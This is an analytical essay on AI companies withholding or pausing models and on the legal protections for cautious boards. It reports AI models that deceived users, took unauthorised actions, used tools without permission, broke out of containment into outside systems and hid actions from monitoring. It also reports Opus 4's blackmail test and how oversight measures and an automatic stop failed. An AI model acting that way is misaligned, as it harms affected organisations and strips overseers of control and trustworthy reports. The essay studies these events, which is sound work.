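In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company released only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news stories, impersonation and automated spam. Its evidence was mostly samples of the model's writing. The most famous, a news report about English-speaking unicorns, was the best of ten tries. OpenAI also promised to discuss the policy publicly again within six months, an early example of an exit condition. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

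The delay kept the full model from researchers for almost nine months, and many of them were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the results. Headlines called the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that did not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI was reviewing its own decision, could not see what people did with the model on their own computers, and had until then released only smaller versions. There was also some independent evidence. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own full-size copy, which cost about $50,000 in computing to train, and no visible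 harm followed. Because that copy was available, OpenAI's restriction withheld very little during its last eleven weeks.

People now usually cite GPT-2 as the example of an AI company raising a false alarm. The precaution was probably unnecessary, but it may still have been sound, since delaying a research model by nine months does little harm and OpenAI reviewed the policy roughly when it had promised to. The misuse OpenAI described did occur later, and since 2024 the company has regularly reported on propagandists and scammers who use ChatGPT. But those people were using far better models, so their misuse doesn't show that the 2019 decision was right.

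### Claude Opus 4 and "precautionary and provisional"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The relevant capability threshold was whether a model could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Opus 4. It applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model crossed the threshold, and called them "precautionary and provisional".

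Part of the published evidence was a small trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic considered this uncomfortably close to the level that would concern it.

"Precautionary" here means that Anthropic acted because it could not rule out a danger, not because it had confirmed one, and "provisional" means that it might change the safeguards as it learned more. This justification is useful because it is a claim about the evidence in May 2025, which later events cannot make false. Ten years without a biological attack would not show that Anthropic could have ruled out the danger at the time.

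Companies can also abuse provisional restrictions, because a company with poor tests can never rule out a risk. A reviewer should ask what result would have been reassuring, and whether the company specified it before running the test. If no later test is held or scheduled, a provisional restriction can become permanent without anyone noticing.

The measure cost Anthropic less than withholding the model would have, because the company could sell Opus 4 from the first day. It still had to run filters that block dangerous answers, and an earlier research version of these filters increased the computing needed to use a model by about 24%. The press paid more attention to a test in which Opus 4 attempted blackmail. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its new security standard about a week earlier, so that it covered fewer of the insiders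 who might steal a model.

Nobody seems to have settled publicly whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released a much stronger model a year later, it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. This suggests that the company was right to have built the filters by then, but it is not evidence about what Opus 4 could do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

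Anthropic had a more definite reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it limited access to 12 launch partners, itself included, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software first.

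Anthropic described three flaws that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Describing the unrepaired flaws would have helped criminals, so for many of these flaws Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can recover the document from its hash, but changing a single letter of the document would change the hash completely. Once Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company wrote the same description in April. A hash can't show that the flaw was serious, and a company could publish hundreds of hashes and reveal only the impressive flaws, so a reviewer should also count the hashes the company never explains.

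The company also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. According to the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time it had published one for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. It also gave up any revenue from general sales, though it planned to charge participants once the free use ran out. Customers without access had to use weaker models.

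Opinion on Anthropic's Mythos divided quickly. The programmer Simon Willison found the risks credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model. Rob Wiblin, who had earlier made a video about the dangers, was "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

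### Was Mythos as capable as Anthropic claimed?

Outsiders had better evidence within two months. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The research organisation Epoch AI then gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Both sides had tended to treat these as one skill.

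Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts at one of the government institute's simulated attacks, where every other model had failed all ten.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But people were also spending far more to find them, including free credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used other AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability.

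Sceptics also argued that no catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. According to Epoch AI, the two models were not equivalent. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and in others both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Newer and harder tests revealed a large gap in their ability to write exploits.

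### Did the restriction help?

Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time, so a reviewer should also ask how they used that time. The company had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. In that report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

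Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in other people's software. Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger with the company's claims:

| Anthropic's findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed in total | 26,153 |
| Entered in the ledger | 2,736 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
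| Withdrawn or duplicates | 247 |
| Fixed | 202 |

Among the findings that both Anthropic's Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic also claimed 421 repairs on its dashboard, about twice as many as the ledger showed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and may gain from finding fault, but the ledger is public, so anyone can repeat the count.

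The restriction therefore seems to have benefited this software less than the early announcements suggested, at least by late summer. The ledger may understate the overall benefit, since big companies such as Mozilla were also finding flaws in their own products. The time available was short in any case, because on 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability.

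Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports other research by Garrity, which found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, about the normal rate. Defenders found and published these flaws, so the figure doesn't show what criminals would have done with a tool they did not have, and it can't settle whether the danger was real.

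### The general release in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. A week later it described its safeguards as robust enough.

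The two statements can be reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong partly because they were imprecise. They sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. Paid outsiders had also failed to find a general way around the filters in over 1,000 hours of trying, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

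A less charitable explanation is that money influenced the timing of the release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. The company's head of product management attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. A record of when each test finished would help show which explanation is right.

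The release does not show that the April restriction was unnecessary, because Fable 5 had filters that Mythos Preview lacked. The first weeks after the release were also a poor test of those filters. According to Digital Policy Alert, Anthropic announced on 12 June that the US government had ordered it to suspend the new models, and the order stayed in force until 30 June.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but after a Wall Street Journal report it confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model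 used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

These faults are serious in a model that people would leave to work alone, and more serious together because users can't correct actions the model conceals. But the press accounts describe the failings only in words. When OpenAI released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it published a *Safety overview* (2026) describing the model's dangers and the protections against them. Outsiders have far less information about how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was.

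*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It describes a report on GPT-6 Astra that the AI Security Institute published the same day. In simulations, that model invented false identities to deceive software developers and carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse still, the decision to withhold it is easy to defend, but it is harder to explain why GPT-6 Astra remained on sale.

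Jackson thought OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit" but was alarmed that the company was the one making the decision. Companies earn more by having the best model, some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors might take advantage of any delay. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

This argument is strong for releases but weaker for withholding, because a company needs nobody's permission to keep a product off the market. A public assessor would still help a cautious company, because it could confirm the test results at the time, so critics would not have to take the company's word for them, and could hold competitors to the same standard.

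OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited between a few days and two months after the planned October launch. This is only a rough measure of the delay, since OpenAI might have planned a November model anyway. But it suggests that the downside of the decision was small enough for even a modest risk to justify it.

The successor's test results also hint at the reasons. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI had apparently made more progress on keeping its models within bounds than on getting them to report honestly. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the company applied the same standard in November as in September.

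### Is withholding a form of marketing?

Critics have dismissed restrictions on AI models as publicity stunts since GPT-2. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review a few days later partly supports him, since it found no clear jump in that skill on a fixed budget. But it did find a clear jump in writing exploits, so the restriction was more than a publicity stunt.

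A company may sincerely fear a danger and also enjoy the publicity from pausing. In the earlier example of a $200 million pause, the threshold for acting was a 1.25% chance of an accident. If the publicity is worth $150 million to the company, the pause costs it only $50 million on balance, and it might pause even if it estimates the chance at only 0.3%. Outsiders can then infer much less about the danger from the pause, so they need to see the evidence itself.

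The charge does not fit GPT-6.1 Astra well. The reason for withholding it, that it deceives people and ignores its instructions, is unflattering compared with "too powerful to sell", especially on the eve of the company's annual developer conference. Jackson expected the accusation anyway, but saw signs that talk of unsafe models was putting investors off.

The motive for a precaution doesn't affect whether it was sound, but it does affect how much to trust claims that nobody else can check, and Schneier is right that "trust us" is a poor substitute for data.

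### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say they looked for weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time to act. Both plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

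It is much too early to judge this decision, because even the size of the danger is unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official American notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That confirmation is valuable, but the public still has to trust officials who can't show their reasons.

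Secrecy also harms bystanders. Bitcoin owners, for example, have to guess whether Bitcoin is affected, because it relies on a branch of mathematics that the companies neither listed as affected nor ruled out. The Rupture Brief also raises the broader concern that two companies and a few officials now hold this knowledge privately.

A later reviewer will want to know how much time the secrecy gained. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, perhaps soon. If a university team publishes the same weakness in three months, secrecy will have gained three months at most, but if nobody does so for five years, it may have gained much more. The reviewer will need the dates of the discoveries, the date of the first report to the government, and the companies' estimates at the time of how soon others would catch up.

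The companies could make this possible without revealing anything dangerous now. They could publish a hash of a full technical account, as Anthropic did for software flaws in April, and state a condition for releasing the account, such as a set date or a certain share of important systems moving to the new standards. The hash would need to use an algorithm that the discovery doesn't affect. The joint statement doesn't include a hash or a condition for publication.

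### How much could a reviewer check?

| Case | Published at the time | Checkable later | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Samples and a small version | Nearly everything about the model, once anyone could run it | Misuse that nobody noticed |
| Claude Opus 4 | Test results | Much of what the released model could do | Whether it crossed the threshold without its filters |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Model card, three repaired flaws, hashes | Its skill at writing exploits, and the ledger of repairs | Attacks that an open release would have caused |
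| GPT-6.1 Astra | Two failings, described in words | Only how its predecessor and successor behaved | Its scores, and how far it fell short |
| Cryptography findings | That weaknesses exist | Whether the companies move their own systems by mid-2027 | The methods, the algorithms and the dates |

Reviewers can generally check the most about models that companies eventually released, and the least about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld completely. A developer that releases a model has to document it, and thousands of users then test the developer's claims, while a developer that cancels a model can stop at a press statement. The developer that cancels avoids some scrutiny in the first week, but has little evidence to show anyone who asks two years later whether the model was really so bad.

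## What did OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 cost, and who objected?

OpenAI published more about its two training pauses in 2026 than about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved. It explained what it had stopped and why, but never said how much either pause cost. Hardly anyone publicly called the pauses excessive. People complained more angrily about the security failures that led to them, and about a separate proposal for the leading companies to slow down together.

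### Two pauses in three months

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident of July, in which OpenAI models being tested got into other companies' computer systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. On 18 August, the company cited both events as reasons for a two-week halt in reinforcement learning.

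During this trial-and-error training, models often run programs and use other tools, so one that misbehaves can do damage long before anyone sells it.

The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training again. The terms of the two pauses appear in OpenAI's August statement, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

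| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 August | 25 September |
| Stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release (two weeks), the largest planned run, and many jobs involving Astra or hacking skills | Training, testing and internal tool use for the most capable models |
| Continued | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on products | Customers' use of existing products |
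| Condition for resuming | For most jobs, a move to systems that met a stricter security standard. For the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | Repairs that OpenAI had checked, and further tests in which attackers try to defeat them |
| Resumed | Job by job, with the largest run still on hold on 18 August | 1 October |

Staff could check most of the summer conditions, since a job either ran on the new systems or did not. The condition for the largest run was much looser, because OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough. The September conditions were more precise than the company's public promise to resume when it was "confident", but OpenAI alone judged whether it had met them. It also did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, so outsiders could not tell for three weeks that the pause was over. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training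 with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident, but it lasted six days from the date OpenAI announced it.

Stopping work on Astra was purely a precaution, because the model was not known to have harmed anyone, while stopping work after the Hugging Face incident was partly an attempt to fix what had already gone wrong. OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). She adds that the company's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" threshold. This helps OpenAI's case, because it wrote the rule before it knew anything about Astra. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already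 rewriting the framework when it announced the pause, so a later reviewer should check the version that applied in August.

The September pause is unusual because it produced visible results. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and Reuters reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so they benefited too. The discoveries show that OpenAI's defences were weaker than it had believed, and it learned this without waiting for an accident. They don't prove that a model in training would have exploited the flaws, and OpenAI could perhaps have run the same tests without stopping everything else.

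### What OpenAI paid

In August OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have incurred this cost even if it had never paused training.

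The only figure OpenAI published for the safeguards is that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. Heath pointed out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) that this does not mean OpenAI's whole computing bill rose by 20%. The company has not said how much of its work the monitoring covers. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI will therefore bear the cost itself, and it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

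Monitoring may well slow OpenAI's work more than the pause did. With a fixed supply of computers, work that needs 20% more computing because of monitoring runs at 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, of its former speed. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing almost nine weeks, compared with two weeks for the halt in reinforcement learning. The loss recurs every year, though it is probably smaller than nine weeks because the 20% applies to running a model and not to the calculations that update it, and because OpenAI can buy more computers.

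Customers hardly noticed the summer pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, and The Next Web reports that Altman said the pause would affect later models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when those models would otherwise have appeared, so outsiders can't measure the effect, even though a precaution's losses are supposed to be easy to see. The loss in September was more definite. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved in the incident and planned a fresh run to replace it, so it wrote off at least some of the computing it had already done.

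### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert is top-priority, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they don't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Without such a rule, an engineer who stops an expensive run has to defend a personal judgement that the danger was serious, which will look poor if the alert proves false. With the rule, the engineer only has to explain why half an hour was not enough to clear the alert. Anyone can assess that explanation using the information available during the half hour, regardless of what the teams discover the next day. The rule also shifts the burden of justification to whoever lets a run continue.

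OpenAI's earlier experience suggests why such a rule is useful. According to the company's later technical report, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were communicating with each other, and decided not to stop the work or tell more senior staff. A rule might not have changed this, since the team may not have received a top-priority alert, but without a default it was easy to carry on.

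The rule can be a good one even if almost every alert is false. An incident like the one in July costs $4 million, counting only the investigation's computing at the low end of the experts' range. If an average pause wastes $100,000 (an invented figure) and stopping in time always prevents such an incident, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real breach is above $100,000 ÷ $4 million, or 2.5%. Up to 39 of every 40 pauses could therefore follow false alarms. Including the harm to other companies would lower the threshold further.

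OpenAI's August statement contains no figures on how often the monitoring interrupts work unnecessarily, so outsiders can't check how well the rule performs. They would need to know how many top-priority alerts the system produced, how many of those alerts staff cleared within half an hour, and how many of the resulting pauses were unnecessary. A very high number of false alarms could weaken the rule by tiring staff, who might then clear alerts without checking them properly.

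The protection also has gaps. The word "conclusively" leaves room to argue that a quicker or cleverer engineer could have cleared the alert. Someone who stops a run because of a hunch or a lower-priority alert has no rule to cite. And a company's public statement does not guarantee that employees who stop a run will be treated fairly when they are considered for promotion.

### When the automatic stop failed

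TechSpot reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

If this was a top-priority alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier under the 30-minute rule. TechSpot gives no reason for the delay. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, which would be a natural mistake. Protecting staff who stop runs is of little use if they think the run has already stopped, which is a good reason to require someone to confirm that it has.

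The person who finally stopped the run was responding to a real alarm, so nobody had grounds to complain about the interruption. The consequences still seem to have been minor. OpenAI nevertheless halted training on all its most capable models, when it could have concluded, as many people do after a near miss, that its safeguards were good enough.

### Reactions to OpenAI's own pauses

These reactions came within weeks, before anyone could know how the pauses would look after a year or two. They are therefore a baseline for comparison with any later hindsight punishment, not yet an example of it.

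Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the summer pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thought the important thing was whether companies gave themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not whether they waited for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate and argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already left. Too little caution can evidently hurt a company as well as too much, at least while its employees are worried and can easily find other jobs. Freedman also expected market pressure to help determine how long the effort lasted.

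On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, its main rival Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic was describing its own safeguards, not attacking OpenAI, but the statement made pausing look like something only a less careful company would need to do. But by 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused work in some training environments, to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems it used for tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

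Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were "a good first step", but he wanted industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent incidents.

Investors' reaction to the pauses is unclear because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Heath found it hard to imagine a listed company making the same announcement without a strong market reaction, though this is a guess. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the market's reaction to the next pause may be easier to measure.

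### The call for a joint slowdown

*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that by early September, executives and researchers at the leading companies were saying that none of them could safely slow down alone. Altman discussed a voluntary joint pause with OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If it postponed a big training run, it could use the computers to serve customers, so it would give up less by pausing than it might appear, though this doesn't show that its safety concern was insincere.

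On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger safety measures and slower development. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, and the call later helped prompt an antitrust suit. AI shares fell when markets opened on Monday. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its competitor AMD 4%. ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, lost 6%, and SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, lost 13%.

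The companies that buy the chips did better. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up between 1% and 2% that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that in a slowdown these companies could stop building data centres and keep earning money from the ones they had. So investors seem to have expected caution to move money from the companies that sell equipment to some of those that buy it, rather than to hurt the whole industry.

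Even that conclusion is uncertain. On the same day, oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%, and investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise rates again. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was happening, because no company had announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected other developers to use any slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and said China was not slowing down. One day's share prices can't separate these explanations, and they are even weaker evidence of what OpenAI's earlier pause cost.

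President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown almost immediately, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the risks a hoax, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal mainly to competition with China.

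Trump was rejecting a national or industry-wide slowdown, which would bind companies that did not want one. He was not ordering anyone to keep training, and OpenAI paused again within two weeks. After that pause, he repeated that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). But that same week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

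### Caution or the failures behind it?

Critics who objected to the pauses themselves would have preferred that OpenAI keep training after the same incidents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, surely would not have. He told Fortune that closely watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring", which is a complaint about what OpenAI failed to do before it paused. The Senate investigation that followed the July breach was also about the breach. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, had wanted OpenAI to stop entirely. His *Pause OpenAI, now*, which he recalls in *I think the answer is we have to shut the labs down* (Marcus, 2026), treated the company as a test case for shutting down developers who cannot control their software.

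Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is harder to classify. In August he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). Less than a week later he said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, and raised the possibility of civil and criminal liability. In the same interview he called the labs' fears a distraction (Roach, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, 2026). These positions are compatible if Huang regards a runaway agent as ordinary negligence that the courts should handle without the whole industry slowing down. They also suit Nvidia's commercial interests, because it sells chips throughout the industry.

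OpenAI deserved criticism for its poor monitoring and failed automatic stop, and pausing should not excuse either. But a company that pauses has to explain why, which gives its critics, and possibly their lawyers, evidence of the failure. A company that quietly fixes the problem and keeps training may escape criticism. Outsiders therefore need ways to find failures without waiting for the company to announce a pause. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, did some of this in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they disclosed several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

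## What protects a company that slows down or withholds a product?

If a company pauses on its own, American law protects it well against shareholders who later think the pause was an expensive mistake. The law does little to stop customers from leaving or boards from dismissing a cautious executive, and it may punish companies that agree to pause together.

### The business judgment rule

Shareholders who think a board has wasted the company's money can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and most other big American companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs these suits even if the company has its offices elsewhere.

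Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that their decision served the company. To overcome it, a shareholder who sues must show that most of the directors had a conflict of interest, that they acted in bad faith, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the shareholder shows this, the directors generally have to prove that the decision was fair to the company. Otherwise, the court leaves the decision alone unless it had no rational purpose.

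In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent because of how they approved its sale. The price was almost 50% above the company's market price, but the directors had approved the sale in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk from the chairman, without reading the agreement or asking for a valuation. Delaware then let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have done this, so shareholders seeking damages from their directors usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

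Judges have explained why they show this restraint. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court called lawsuits "a most imperfect device" for evaluating business decisions, because a reasoned choice may look like "a wild hunch viewed years later". The court, applying Connecticut law, still let that suit continue because the bank had kept lending to a struggling property developer when it had little to gain and a lot to lose. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), shareholders claimed that the bank's directors had ignored warnings about risky mortgages. Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery let a claim about the departing chief executive's pay proceed but dismissed the mortgage claim, writing that it is "almost impossible" for a court to determine in hindsight whether directors evaluated risk properly.

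In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, telling people to ignore hindsight made almost no difference. The rule also avoids this problem, because Delaware's judges look at who decided, what those people read and whether they stood to gain, and mostly don't have to estimate how likely the harm seemed.

Citigroup's directors had taken too much risk, whereas a company that pauses gives up income, so a closer precedent is the Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). The Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team without floodlights at their stadium, and a shareholder claimed that this was costing the club money. Philip Wrigley, the club's president, allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case without asking whether floodlights would have paid for themselves.

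Suppose a board approves the $200 million pause from the earlier example. The directors have read the test results and an estimate that the chance of a $20 billion accident is 5%. They have discussed cheaper measures, and none of them owns shares in a rival. Two years later, no accident has happened and a shareholder sues. The suit would very probably fail before trial, because the shareholder could not point to a defect in how the board decided. The board might win even if the estimate was poor, since the rule protects honest mistakes.

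One weakness in this protection is that it can depend on the board's motive. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the advertising site Craigslist, Chandler held that directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation cannot openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. A board that says it is pausing purely for humanity's sake, whatever the effect on the company, takes an unnecessary legal risk, because it can nearly always give a commercial reason as well, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers' trust.

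Delaware law is, if anything, harder on directors who neglect safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused three deaths from listeria, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. These suits are difficult to win too, but directors still face more legal risk from shareholders for ignoring a warning than for acting on one that turns out to be false.

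### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding document commits it to a stated public benefit. Under Delaware's statute, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and that public benefit. They meet their duties in doing so if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. This avoids most of the problem raised by the Craigslist case, because directors can give public safety as a reason in its own right.

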